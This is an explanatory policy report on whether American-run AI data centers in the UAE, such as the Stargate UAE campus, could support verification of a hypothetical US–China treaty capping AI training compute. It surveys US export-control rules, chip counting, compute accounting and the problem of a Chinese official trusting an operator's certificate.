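# US-run AI data centers abroad as treaty monitoring, and whether China would trust them

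## What the sites are and what treaty monitoring would ask of them

American technology companies are helping to build and run very large data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). These centers hold the specialized processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The United States restricts exports of these processors, largely to keep them from China, and the Emirati government has promised safeguards in return for receiving them.

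Researchers who worry about advanced AI have been working out how the United States and China could police a treaty limiting its development. Much of the difficulty lies in verification, the process by which one party gains well-founded confidence that another is complying. Somebody would have to check data centers, including American ones. The Emirati sites already operate under controls, which might give treaty monitors a head start, but a Chinese official might equally see those controls as an interested party's assurances about its own conduct.

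### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The biggest of the projects is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, which the presidents of both countries helped unveil in May 2025. The plan was for 5 gigawatts of data centers on 10 square miles of land, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Engineers measure a data center's size by its electrical power because the power supply largely determines how many processors it can run. The full campus would need a quarter of the electricity the UAE now consumes, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (The National, 2026).

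Stargate UAE is only the first phase of the campus, though people often confuse the two. It is a 1-gigawatt cluster that will cost about $30 billion. Its partners are OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT; Oracle, a cloud-computing company; Nvidia, the leading designer of AI processors; Cisco, which makes networking equipment; the Japanese investor SoftBank; and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that leads the whole project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* in The Straits Times.

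G42, a company close to the ruling family, builds the campus and operates it with American companies, though the Commerce Department did not specify who does what. The department reserved the computing capacity for US "hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon) and for other cloud providers with approval. Ownership of the machines is less clear. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* quotes Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, describing clusters in the UAE as "used and owned by G42". The campus is therefore only loosely "American-run", since American firms supply the technology, share in the operation and are the intended tenants, but G42 seems to own some of the hardware.

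It is uncertain how much of the campus is running in late 2026, and the published figures disagree. *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that in May the Emirati ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced that the first chips had arrived and that the first 200 megawatts would come online "very soon". His embassy's website promises 500 megawatts in 2026. The lower figure looks safer, since Reuters was still using it in September. In early October, *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, in the Colombian newspaper El Colombiano, described the 200-megawatt block as almost finished. On 27 October, however, The National called Stargate UAE's progress unclear and noted that everything beyond Stargate UAE was still only planned. Treaty monitors arriving now would find at most about 4 percent of the planned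 capacity running.

The Stargate UAE campus may never be built as a single site. In March 2026, soon after war broke out between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE. A month later, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the Stargate site, whose location had not been public. It is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Sources told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that Emirati authorities now lean toward a network of data centers across the country, with some underground and the most sensitive, such as those for military data, possibly inside mountains. G42 says work is going as planned, and EnterpriseAM reported in late October that the new layout was still not final (*Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure*, 2026). If the authorities adopt it, inspectors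 would have more sites to inspect, and some of them would hold a foreign military's data.

### Why an agreement would probably count chips

Negotiators who want to limit AI need to limit something that a rival can observe. Ideas and software travel invisibly. Computation is easier to watch, because developers train the most capable models by running enormous numbers of calculations on AI chips, meaning processors built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's Blackwell series. The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The total FLOP of a training run measures the computation that went into the model:

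total FLOP = number of chips × useful FLOP per second from each chip × seconds of running time

Suppose an agreement forbade training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and each chip delivered 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second, the right order of magnitude for current Nvidia chips. A site with 100,000 chips would reach the limit in under twelve days, while a site with 1,000 chips would need more than three years. The limit is worth writing down because only someone with a very large number of chips could break it quickly.

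Large numbers of chips are also harder to hide than most things about AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to check such agreements, with the United States and China in mind. It recommends that governments track chips and not count on spotting secret data centers, because the chip supply chain is narrow and monitors could follow chips from the factory. Visitors to a site can count the chips. Developers like to keep them close together, because large training runs lose efficiency when they are far apart, and they use a lot of power. Drawing one gigawatt all year uses nearly 9 terawatt-hours, while all the data centers in the UAE together used about 3 in 2025, according to a Wood Mackenzie estimate cited by The National.

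Total FLOP is still a crude measure of danger. Scher and Thiergart treat it as a proxy that becomes less reliable as better algorithms get more out of the same computation. They add that governments may later need to cover what happens after the main training run, including the everyday running of finished models. They also worry about distributed training, in which many modest sites of, say, 5,000 chips cooperate on one large run. Twenty such sites would equal the 100,000-chip site in the example, minus whatever they lost to slow connections. The Emirati plan to scatter the campus therefore matters for more than air defense, because monitors under a treaty could not safely ignore the small sites.

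### Declarations, inspections and the missing 3 percent

The easiest way to learn about a rival's chips is self-reporting, in which the rival describes its own conduct and the other party does not independently check it. A declaration is a formal self-report that an agreement requires and that inspections then test. In an on-site inspection, staff of the other party or of an international body visit a declared or suspected site.

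In the simplest scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, inspectors go to the declared data centers, count the chips and put up security cameras so that none can leave unnoticed. Governments could start on this immediately if they were willing to open the doors. The count establishes where the chips are. It does not establish what they are doing, and for that the two researchers turn to "compute accounting": the data center keeps a log of its chips' work, inspectors test the entries, and the operator then argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. (A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour.)

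That last step is harder than it sounds. With the round numbers above, a forbidden run uses about 28 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours available in a year, so one forbidden run would take up a little over 3 percent of the site's time. Even an inspector who confirmed 90 percent of the log would leave enough unconfirmed time for three forbidden runs. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about verification in general, given enough political will, but they rate this goal as difficult and think most of the technical tools for it need years of development.

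### Checking for leaks and checking for restraint

The existing controls in the Emirates are meant for export-control compliance, not treaty monitoring. Officials want to know whether chips, or remote access to chips, have leaked to China or another barred user. Reuters reported that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China as part of the deal for American technology. G42 is also piloting a system called the Common Operating Picture, which the UAE Embassy says gives US partners a live view of the American AI chips in the country and the work they do. Helberg praised it for giving American policymakers assurance.

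Treaty monitors would have to find out whether each party, including the United States, was keeping to a limit, and persuade Beijing of the answer. This differs from enforcing export controls, as two hypothetical cases show. In the first, OpenAI trains a model at the Abu Dhabi site with ten times the computation that a treaty allows. The United States has broken the treaty without violating export controls, because every user is authorized and no chip has moved. In the second, a Chinese firm rents a few hundred chips there through a shell company to run a customer-service chatbot. American export officials would treat this as the kind of leak they are trying to stop, though it breaks no treaty limit on training.

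Current American monitoring and treaty monitoring both start from an inventory of chips, and both need some record of who used them and for what. The embassy claims that the Common Operating Picture tracks every workload on the cluster. If the finished system does, G42 will hold much of the data needed for compute accounting, but the embassy's page is promotional and describes a pilot, so this is uncertain. American officials now do the checking, but under a treaty they would be among the people checked. Their approval of a record would then not be a good enough reason for anyone who suspects them to trust it.

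### A certificate from Abu Dhabi

No agreement limiting AI development is in force between the United States and China. The closest they have come is two recent undertakings. President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As reported, neither undertaking caps training compute or requires anyone to declare a data center.

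So the test has to be hypothetical. Suppose the treaty with the 10²⁶ limit has been in force for a year. The American operator of the Abu Dhabi site certifies that no forbidden training took place there, and a Chinese official must decide how far to trust the certificate.

By itself it is worth very little, and the official need not think Americans unusually dishonest to conclude this. Evidence supports a claim only so far as one would be less likely to see that evidence if the claim were false. An operator that had kept to the limit would sign. An operator that had broken it would almost certainly sign too. Probability theory puts the point as a multiplication:

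odds of compliance afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if the site complied ÷ chance of the evidence if it cheated)

Suppose the official initially thinks compliance is four times as likely as cheating, which is a probability of 80 percent. If compliant and cheating operators both always sign the certificate, the fraction in brackets is 1, and reading the certificate leaves her estimate unchanged. Suppose there is also an on-site inspection, and the inspectors catch cheating half the time and never accuse a compliant operator. If they find no violation, the fraction is 2, and her odds rise to eight to one, or about 89 percent.

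But it has done so only if she believes the inspectors would have reported a violation to her. If they answer to Washington, or to an Emirati government that depends on Washington for its chips, she may suspect they would have filed a clean report either way, and the fraction moves back toward 1. Better instruments do not fix this, because she doubts that bad news would reach her.

She would also notice how little the certificate covers. The United States has far more computing capacity at home than in the Gulf, so an American company that meant to break the limit would have little reason to do it in Abu Dhabi. The operator's statement could be entirely true even if the forbidden run took place in Texas.

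## What control Washington holds over the Emirati sites

Washington's authority over the campus in Abu Dhabi comes from the chips. American companies design them, so American export law applies when they leave the United States and when somebody later resells or moves them abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, decides who may receive them.

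BIS can require an export license, which is government permission to ship a controlled item to a particular buyer. Officials can attach conditions to a license, including regular reports or site visits, so a license can serve partly as an inspection agreement. BIS can also write general rules that forbid certain customers or uses. Companies find these less burdensome, but general rules don't normally require regular reports to Washington on how the chips are used. Between 2024 and 2026, American policy in the UAE shifted from licenses toward general rules, so a future treaty monitor would have fewer existing reporting and inspection requirements to build on.

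### Early promises and an inspection right

The oldest arrangement is private. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. The two companies also signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". They drew it up in consultation with the American and Emirati governments, but neither government was a party. A security assurance is a promise by a chip buyer or its government about protection, use and reporting, given in return for access to chips. In this agreement, Microsoft and G42 agreed to comply with American and international law on trade, security and responsible AI.

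Microsoft and G42 do not appear to have published the full text of their agreement, so outsiders cannot tell what G42 must report or whether any of it reaches Washington. The agreement probably still binds them, because a change in export rules does not cancel a contract between two companies, and Microsoft is still among G42's investors, according to EnterpriseAM. But the parties to a contract normally enforce it themselves, so Microsoft would be policing a company it partly owns.

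In October 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* extended the validated end user program to foreign data centers. A validated end user is a foreign company that BIS has vetted in advance, so suppliers can ship to it without seeking a new license each time. Operators who wanted this status had to accept reporting requirements and on-site inspections by US government representatives, according to Silicon UK's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*. Their host governments might also have had to give assurances, and BIS planned to limit the quantity and type of technology going to each site.

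The terms of the American validated end user program for data centers came closer than any other published American terms to what a treaty would need, because they let officials of another country inspect a data center in person. Probably nobody ever used them in the Emirates. BIS had not publicly named any approved data center when the law firm Nixon Peabody described the program in *New data center validated end user authorization* (2024).

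The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have gone much further. It set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and created "universal" and "national" versions of validated status. A universal validated end user could build data centers almost anywhere outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, provided that it kept to limits on its computing power in each region, according to the notice to exporters *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*. Security obligations for these companies were due to begin on 15 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). But the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. The same measure abolished the 2024 data center program, according to Holland & Knight's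 *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), and so ended the inspection right.

### The framework and the first large approval

Days after the United States dropped the Diffusion Rule, it agreed with the UAE on a framework for cooperation. The published version, the Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is a four-paragraph press release. It commits the partners to building the first gigawatt of the campus to "robust US security standards", which it does not specify, and to a working group that would "implement, monitor and assess progress". The group also covers Emirati investment in the United States, so "progress" may have more to do with money and construction than with what the chips compute. The group's findings go to the two governments. BIS still cites the framework as a basis for its policy, so it seems to remain in effect.

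The Commerce Department imposed more specific duties in November 2025, when it authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised that BIS would monitor compliance on an ongoing basis. G42 therefore has to report to BIS, but the department did not publish the requirements or explain how it would check compliance.

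The quantity was modest for the Gulf. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an analysis by Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, estimates that 35,000 chips are enough for a 100-megawatt data center, 2 percent of the planned campus. G42 had earlier sought 100,000 chips a year. The 35,000 chips would still matter to a treaty monitor because, at a round figure of 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second each, they could reach the imagined treaty limit of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 33 days.

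### The July 2026 rule

BIS changed the system again when G42 had received only a first batch, of unannounced size. The new rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, took effect on 10 July 2026. BIS sorts countries into groups that determine how easily American goods can be exported to them. It removed the UAE from two groups for countries that raise concerns about missiles and about chemical and biological weapons, and added it to Country Group A:5, which is for the closest US partners.

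Many newspapers took this to mean that the Emirates could now buy advanced chips freely. That overstates it, as Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) pointed out, because BIS has to approve recipients by name. For advanced chips, BIS kept the license requirement for the country as a whole and then exempted the recipients on a list, called supplement no. 8:

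- UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces, but excluding state-owned companies and government contractors.
- G42, including its cloud subsidiary, and Core42, G42's cloud-computing division.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, together with their subsidiaries.

The government agencies and the American companies can also use a broader exemption for sensitive goods, such as thermal cameras for guarding a data center, but G42 and Core42 cannot, as Steptoe (2026) noted. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, is not on the list, though BIS said it intends to look favorably on license applications involving the fund.

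The exemption applies only if the recipient and "all end users" are on the list. G42 could probably still rent its chips to customers who are not on it. BIS had long advised that renting out computing capacity is a service outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. On that view, the renter is not an end user of the chip, so the list restricts who holds the hardware but not who uses it remotely.

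Other companies can ask to join. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS can weigh an applicant's compliance record, but the published procedure does not require successful applicants to send reports or admit inspectors.

Some of the older duties survive. Part 744 of the export regulations still requires a license for certain dangerous uses and barred users, even where none would otherwise be necessary, and BIS stated that a place on the list does not override it. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) notes that exporters must still screen their customers and keep records. Companies hold those records for five years, and BIS can request them. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with the local authorities to catch smuggling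 networks. The rule describes that officer's work as monitoring trade and creates no right to enter a data center and examine what the chips are running.

BIS expects the change to reduce license applications by about 50 a year. That saves little paperwork, but each application also gave officials a chance to ask questions and set terms.

### Whether the old conditions still bind

Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy concluded in July that G42 could now buy millions of chips without the security conditions on earlier shipments. They also argued that the change removed the limits on Chinese companies using Emirati data centers remotely, because those limits existed only as license terms.

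The license's security conditions no longer apply to new shipments to G42, because G42 no longer needs a license. Other companies in the UAE still need one unless they are on the list of exempt companies, and BIS can still attach terms to it.

In *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, Combs (2026) reports that Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, disputed "inaccurate" commentary on the rule and said the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security. He has an obvious interest in the matter. Closer ties may make Emirati companies more careful, but they would not replace the reports that BIS could previously demand. The most likely substitute is the Common Operating Picture, G42's pilot system for showing its American partners what the chips are doing, but the July rule does not require G42 to run it.

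It is less clear whether G42 must still report on chips it received before July 2026. The new BIS rule does not address existing licenses, but a general provision of the export regulations, section 750.7(i), releases exporters and foreign buyers from license conditions once the same goods can go to them without a license. If BIS applies it here, G42's reporting duties on its first batch ended in July 2026, as did its duties on later chips. BIS may have put some of these duties into a separate agreement that would outlast the license. The Commerce Department's remark that it was "engaging with the companies" over the requirements is consistent with that. Without the documents, it is safer to assume that the duties have lapsed.

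According to EnterpriseAM, the Saudi company Humain still holds a license, while the UAE has a standing status. Humain's conditions can therefore be attached to its license. On paper, Washington may now receive fuller reports from Riyadh than from Abu Dhabi, even though it trusts Abu Dhabi more.

### Chinese customers at a distance

The argument about remote access was stronger in July, when Leber and his colleagues wrote, than it is now. At the time, American rules clearly restricted shipping advanced chips to Chinese companies but left unclear whether a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a third country. BIS's old advice about cloud services suggested that it could.

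BIS now disputes this history. When it explained a new rule in November 2026, it claimed that an existing control had always covered chips when a Chinese company remotely used more than half of their computing power. Holland & Knight report that BIS invited companies that had read the control more narrowly to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such assertions "contestable". Even on BIS's reading, the control would not have applied to a Chinese company renting 40 percent of a site.

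The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November and closes most of that gap. Anyone supplying advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The same limit covers customers from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS placed the limit in part 744, which overrides the exemptions in supplement no. 8, so it also applies to G42 and the American companies in the Emirates.

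The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's computing speed. TechCrunch calculated that this is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Newer chips are faster, so it would take fewer of them to reach the threshold. At 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second each, 750 chips would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. A Chinese company that stayed below the threshold couldn't train a model near the imagined treaty limit in a useful time.

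BIS also tried to close some obvious loopholes in the limit. It counts "linked data centers" together when they pool their work over a network, so an Emirati campus spread over several sites could not avoid the limit by dividing its customers among them. The limit also applies when a company outside China trains models for a Chinese one. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the limit covers chips already in place, so an operator that later begins to sell this kind of access must get permission even though the hardware has not moved. Operators who were already selling it have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. The limit does not cover systems that only recommend products or content to shoppers and social media users.

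Private companies do much of the checking. Data centers are supposed to investigate who owns and controls their customers. Chip suppliers must ask for the results and warn buyers that selling large amounts of access to Chinese companies will require a license, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If a buyer refuses to answer, the supplier must treat the refusal as a warning sign. These rules give data center operators a reason to keep good records of who their customers are, which a treaty monitor would also want, but the records need not show how much computation an approved customer used or what it trained.

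The limit may not last in its present form. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. It announced in a press release (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The law firm WilmerHale interprets this as a sign of disagreement inside the government. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale also questions the rule's legal basis. BIS had earlier urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate remote access. A company challenging the rule in court could cite this as evidence that BIS lacks the authority.

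### Must G42 become American?

G42 and Core42 stay on the list only until 6 April 2027. In its explanation of the July rule, BIS wrote that if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to keep their status. The regulation itself does not include that condition. Under its text, the two approvals expire on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. So even if G42 became a U.S. company, it would seem to need some action from BIS to keep its status.

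BIS did not define what counts as a US company. Export lawyers told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such language and did not know how G42 could satisfy it. Registering in an American state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority stake or put the most sensitive parts of its business under American control with a separate board. According to Leber and his colleagues, Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of the company.

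Nothing public shows that this has happened. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake, but did not name a buyer. G42 points to its American shareholders and subsidiaries and declines to discuss its plans further. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that Abu Dhabi is more likely to try to keep the status than to restructure for it.

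G42 also has a commercial reason to hesitate about becoming an American company. It sells "sovereign AI" to governments in the Middle East and Africa, promising them the legal and political control they would have over their own machines. If G42 became American, US law enforcement officers with a warrant could obtain its data wherever it was stored. That would give Washington legal access to the company's records, but customers might dislike it.

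If nobody acts before April, G42 will again need a license for new chips, and officials could again demand reports and inspections, the strictest form of American oversight, as a condition of granting it. The administration could also renew the approval without conditions. EnterpriseAM's experts suspect that the deadline may be meant to give Washington bargaining power, or even a way to take a stake in G42.

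### Chips that report where they are

Some members of Congress would rather build part of the monitoring into the chips. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have some means of verifying their location, and exporters would have to tell BIS if a chip turned up somewhere it should not be. This would help BIS find smuggled chips, whether or not China accepted the reports as evidence. Neither the July rule nor the law firms' accounts of the November rule include such a requirement. The bill will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027.

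### Who is entitled to look

Under each of these instruments, information goes to the American government, the Emirati government or the companies themselves. None of the published terms gives a third country a right to see anything. The May 2025 framework refers only to its two signatories, the Commerce Department's statement of November 2025 leaves monitoring to BIS, and the July rule has no provision for outside observers. The law firms describe no such provision in the November rule either. The Microsoft–G42 agreement could contain one, but it would be surprising if the two companies promised access to a government that neither of their own governments trusts with the technology.

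One of the American export license exceptions that the July rule opened more widely to the UAE covers, among other things, inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The exception governs the shipment of goods and does not let anyone into a data center.

| Instrument | Right or duty | Who sees the result | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 assurance agreement (April 2024) | Both companies follow American and international rules on trade and security | Microsoft and G42; any reports to governments are not public | Probably still binding as a contract |
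| Data center validated end-user program (October 2024) | Operators send reports and admit US inspectors | US government | Abolished in November 2026 |
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Worldwide licensing, with security duties for approved operators | US government | Never enforced; formally rescinded in November 2026 |
| US–UAE framework (May 2025) | Unspecified "US security standards" and a joint working group | The two governments | Still a stated basis for US policy |
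| Approval of up to 35,000 chips for G42 (November 2025) | Unpublished security and reporting requirements | BIS | Not needed for new shipments; probably lapsed for delivered chips |
| July 2026 rule | License-free chips for listed recipients; exporters screen customers and keep records | Exporters, and BIS on request | In force; G42 and Core42 lose their status on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts |
| November 2026 rule | License for large-scale remote access by Chinese companies; checks on customers | Data centers, chip suppliers and BIS | In force, with comments open and its legal basis in question |
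| Chip Security Act (introduced May 2025) | Exported chips verify their location | Exporters and BIS | A bill; the BIS rules above contain no such duty |

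## The case that American operation could become a base for monitoring

Nobody seems to have argued in print that the Emirati data centers could help verify a treaty between the United States and China. The closest argument is in *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), an issue brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Pablo Chavez, who used to lead public policy at Google Cloud, thinks the Gulf deals could become "prototypes" for later American AI partnerships, because rules about security and responsible use can be built into a data center's contracts and technical systems. But he wants these partnerships to strengthen American influence against China.

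Officials and companies involved in the Emirati controls also expect to reuse them in friendly countries. In testimony to Congress in February 2026, Helberg called G42's monitoring plan "a pilot for a potential model" (Combs 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). G42 has offered the plan as a model for Pax Silica, a State Department partnership on technology supply chains whose members are friendly to the United States.

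A treaty would probably require each side to declare its chips and the large jobs run on them. An American company that runs a data center in Abu Dhabi already needs to know most of this, so treaty monitors could start from its existing records and spend their effort checking them.

### What an operator already knows

A data center operator tracks its chips to repair them, its electricity use to pay for it, its customers to bill them, and its large jobs to schedule them. It would keep most of these records even if no government asked for them.

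Government pressure has added some more oversight. Under the 2024 agreement with Microsoft, according to Chavez, G42 checks its customers to keep Chinese entities out, and a joint committee is supposed to review compliance every quarter. Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. The Next Web reports that Microsoft also gained the right to audit how G42 uses its technology. But these terms seem to cover only the parts of G42's data centers where Microsoft runs its own cloud service. As of October 2025, Chavez had found no equivalent agreement for Stargate UAE.

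G42's pilot system would go further if it works as described. The UAE Embassy claims that it tracks every "token" on the cluster. In AI, a token usually means one of the small chunks of text or other data that a model processes. If G42 means the same thing, its counts could help estimate training compute. By a common rule of thumb, for a model that uses all its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on every token:

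training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A model with a trillion parameters would reach the hypothetical treaty limit of 10²⁶ FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens. A monitor would need both the model's size and the token count to calculate this. The embassy describes the tracking as a way to confirm that only authorized users get in, which doesn't require recording a model's size.

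The table below matches an operator's ordinary records to duties a treaty might impose. The duties come from proposals by Scher and Thiergart and from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which sets out six layers of checks on large-scale AI development.

| Operator's record | Treaty duty it could support | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Chip serial numbers and locations | Declare how many chips a site holds, so that inspectors can match a sample to the racks | Chips the operator left off the list; what any chip computed |
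| Deliveries, repairs and disposals | Explain changes in the count between visits | Where a discarded chip went afterwards |
| Electricity use | Confirm that the declared chips exist and were running | Whether they were training a model or answering users |
| Customer names and contracts | Name who is responsible for each large block of chips | What the customer ran, or whom it was acting for |
| Job log (chips used, start and end times) | Declare large training runs; account for chip-hours | Whether the log is complete; whether several jobs belong to one run |
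| Network traffic between servers | Test whether a job communicated as its description implies | Traffic on links that nobody monitors |
| Staff and visitor entry logs | Give inspectors a list of people to interview | What those people saw |

### Counting chips at 200 megawatts

The chip count is the easiest of these records for outsiders to check. In May 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, cited the size of the hardware to defend the Gulf deals. He wrote that a security agreement and a "trust but verify" approach could easily prevent the diversion of chips to China, since they are "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase" (The National, *Trump AI diplomacy*). That July he added that the newest equipment is about 2.4 meters tall, with servers weighing 1,600 kilograms, and that anyone moving it would be "very easy to see" (The National, 2025).

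Ronald Reagan made "trust but verify" famous in nuclear arms talks with the Soviet Union, where each side wanted to check the other. Sacks was talking about a partner guarding American goods against China, and he did not propose that anyone check what American companies did with their own chips. But his point about size also applies to a treaty. If the equipment is hard to remove unnoticed, an inspector's count should stay roughly accurate until the next visit. The count would be less reliable for the smaller eight-chip servers that Nvidia also sells, because they fit in a van.

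An accurate count of a site's chips puts an upper limit on what it could train. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated that 5 gigawatts could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, The National reported. That is 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. At that rate, the campus's first 200-megawatt block would support about 100,000 chips.

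Suppose each chip can perform 2.25×10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak, which is Nvidia's rating for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and that a training run achieves 30 percent of the peak:

100,000 × 2.25×10¹⁵ × 0.30 = 6.75×10¹⁹ FLOP per second

10²⁶ ÷ 6.75×10¹⁹ ≈ 1.5 million seconds, or about 17 days

The 30 percent is an assumption. At 40 percent the run would take 13 days, and at 20 percent it would take 26.

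The number of chips is uncertain too. The Just Security estimate of 35,000 newer chips for every 100 megawatts implies only 70,000 in this block, which would need a little over 24 days. Chavez gives 100,000 chips for the whole first gigawatt, which is five times as much power per chip as in Heim's estimate. Treaty monitors would do better to count the chips than to infer the number from the power supply.

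Under every estimate, the 200-megawatt block could break the limit in less than a month. At 17 days a run, it could do so about 21 times a year. An inspector who counted exactly 100,000 chips could not tell from that count whether the block had done 21 forbidden runs or none. The ceiling is more useful for a small site, which inspectors could visit less often as long as it wasn't pooling its work with other sites.

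### Turning a job log into a declaration

To learn what the chips did, monitors would need the job log. Developers save a model's state as they train it and can resume later, so one training run can span several jobs. Suppose the largest job in the log used 20,000 chips for 30 days. On the same assumptions, it took 3.5×10²⁵ FLOP, about a third of the limit. Three such jobs could be parts of a single run of 1.05×10²⁶ FLOP, just over the limit. The log would have to record which earlier job, if any, each job continued. An operator that only rents out chips has little business reason to ask customers for this information.

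The operator would also write the log itself. Arms control agreements normally begin with each side's account of its own forces, so this need not rule the log out. Under New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, each country gave the other updated figures on its missiles, launchers and warheads twice a year. Every missile had its own identifier, much as a chip has a serial number, and inspectors could compare the identifiers at a base with the list. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, also starts with declarations and then checks them. The operator of a chip cluster would declare its workloads, and the treaty's technical body would arrange to rerun some of them.

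A declaration helps inspectors because it commits the operator to details that they can test. Imagine that the operator of the 100,000-chip site hides one 17-day forbidden run by filling that time in the log with invented jobs. The false entries cover 4.7 percent of the year's chip-hours. Inspectors divide the log into equal blocks of chip-hours, choose 50 at random, and re-run a small part of each on chips that both sides trust:

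chance of finding a false block = 1 − (1 − 0.047)⁵⁰ ≈ 91 percent

This assumes that re-running a false block always exposes it and that the operator can't influence which blocks the inspectors choose. If the operator is allowed to exclude 10 percent of the site's time from the draw, perhaps because the work is military, it can put the forbidden run there and the inspectors will never find it. Scher and Thiergart also warn that computing facilities both sides trust for the re-running would be hard to build. Inspectors could sample the operator's existing records, but the parties would still have to build the means of testing them.

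### Who answers for the site, and who might talk

Scher and Thiergart argue that concentrating AI chips in a few countries makes verification easier because fewer governments have to take part. Concentrating them in a few companies helps in a similar way, since a treaty party could require records from a handful of large operators far more easily than from thousands of small chip owners. If the United States signed a treaty, it could write this requirement into American law, and Microsoft or Oracle would have to follow it in Abu Dhabi as well as in Texas.

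American companies may hold most of the chips in the UAE. Chavez describes a preliminary 2025 plan to send up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year there, of which 400,000 would go to American firms and 100,000 to G42. Under that plan, American law could reach four in five of the chips through the companies operating them.

Washington can also withhold chips. *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* (Hussain 2026) suggests making each year's chip imports depend on Emirati cooperation, which would include location trackers in the chips and a report after each shipment. The aim is to stop the chips from being diverted, but the reports would also amount to a running inventory that a treaty could use. Washington gave up some of this bargaining power when it lifted the license conditions on G42's new chips in July 2026.

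However, a single data center can have more than one accountable operator. Chavez expects companies such as OpenAI and Oracle to operate the AI systems at Stargate UAE, while the Emirati side runs the buildings. A treaty would need to specify which company is responsible for each record.

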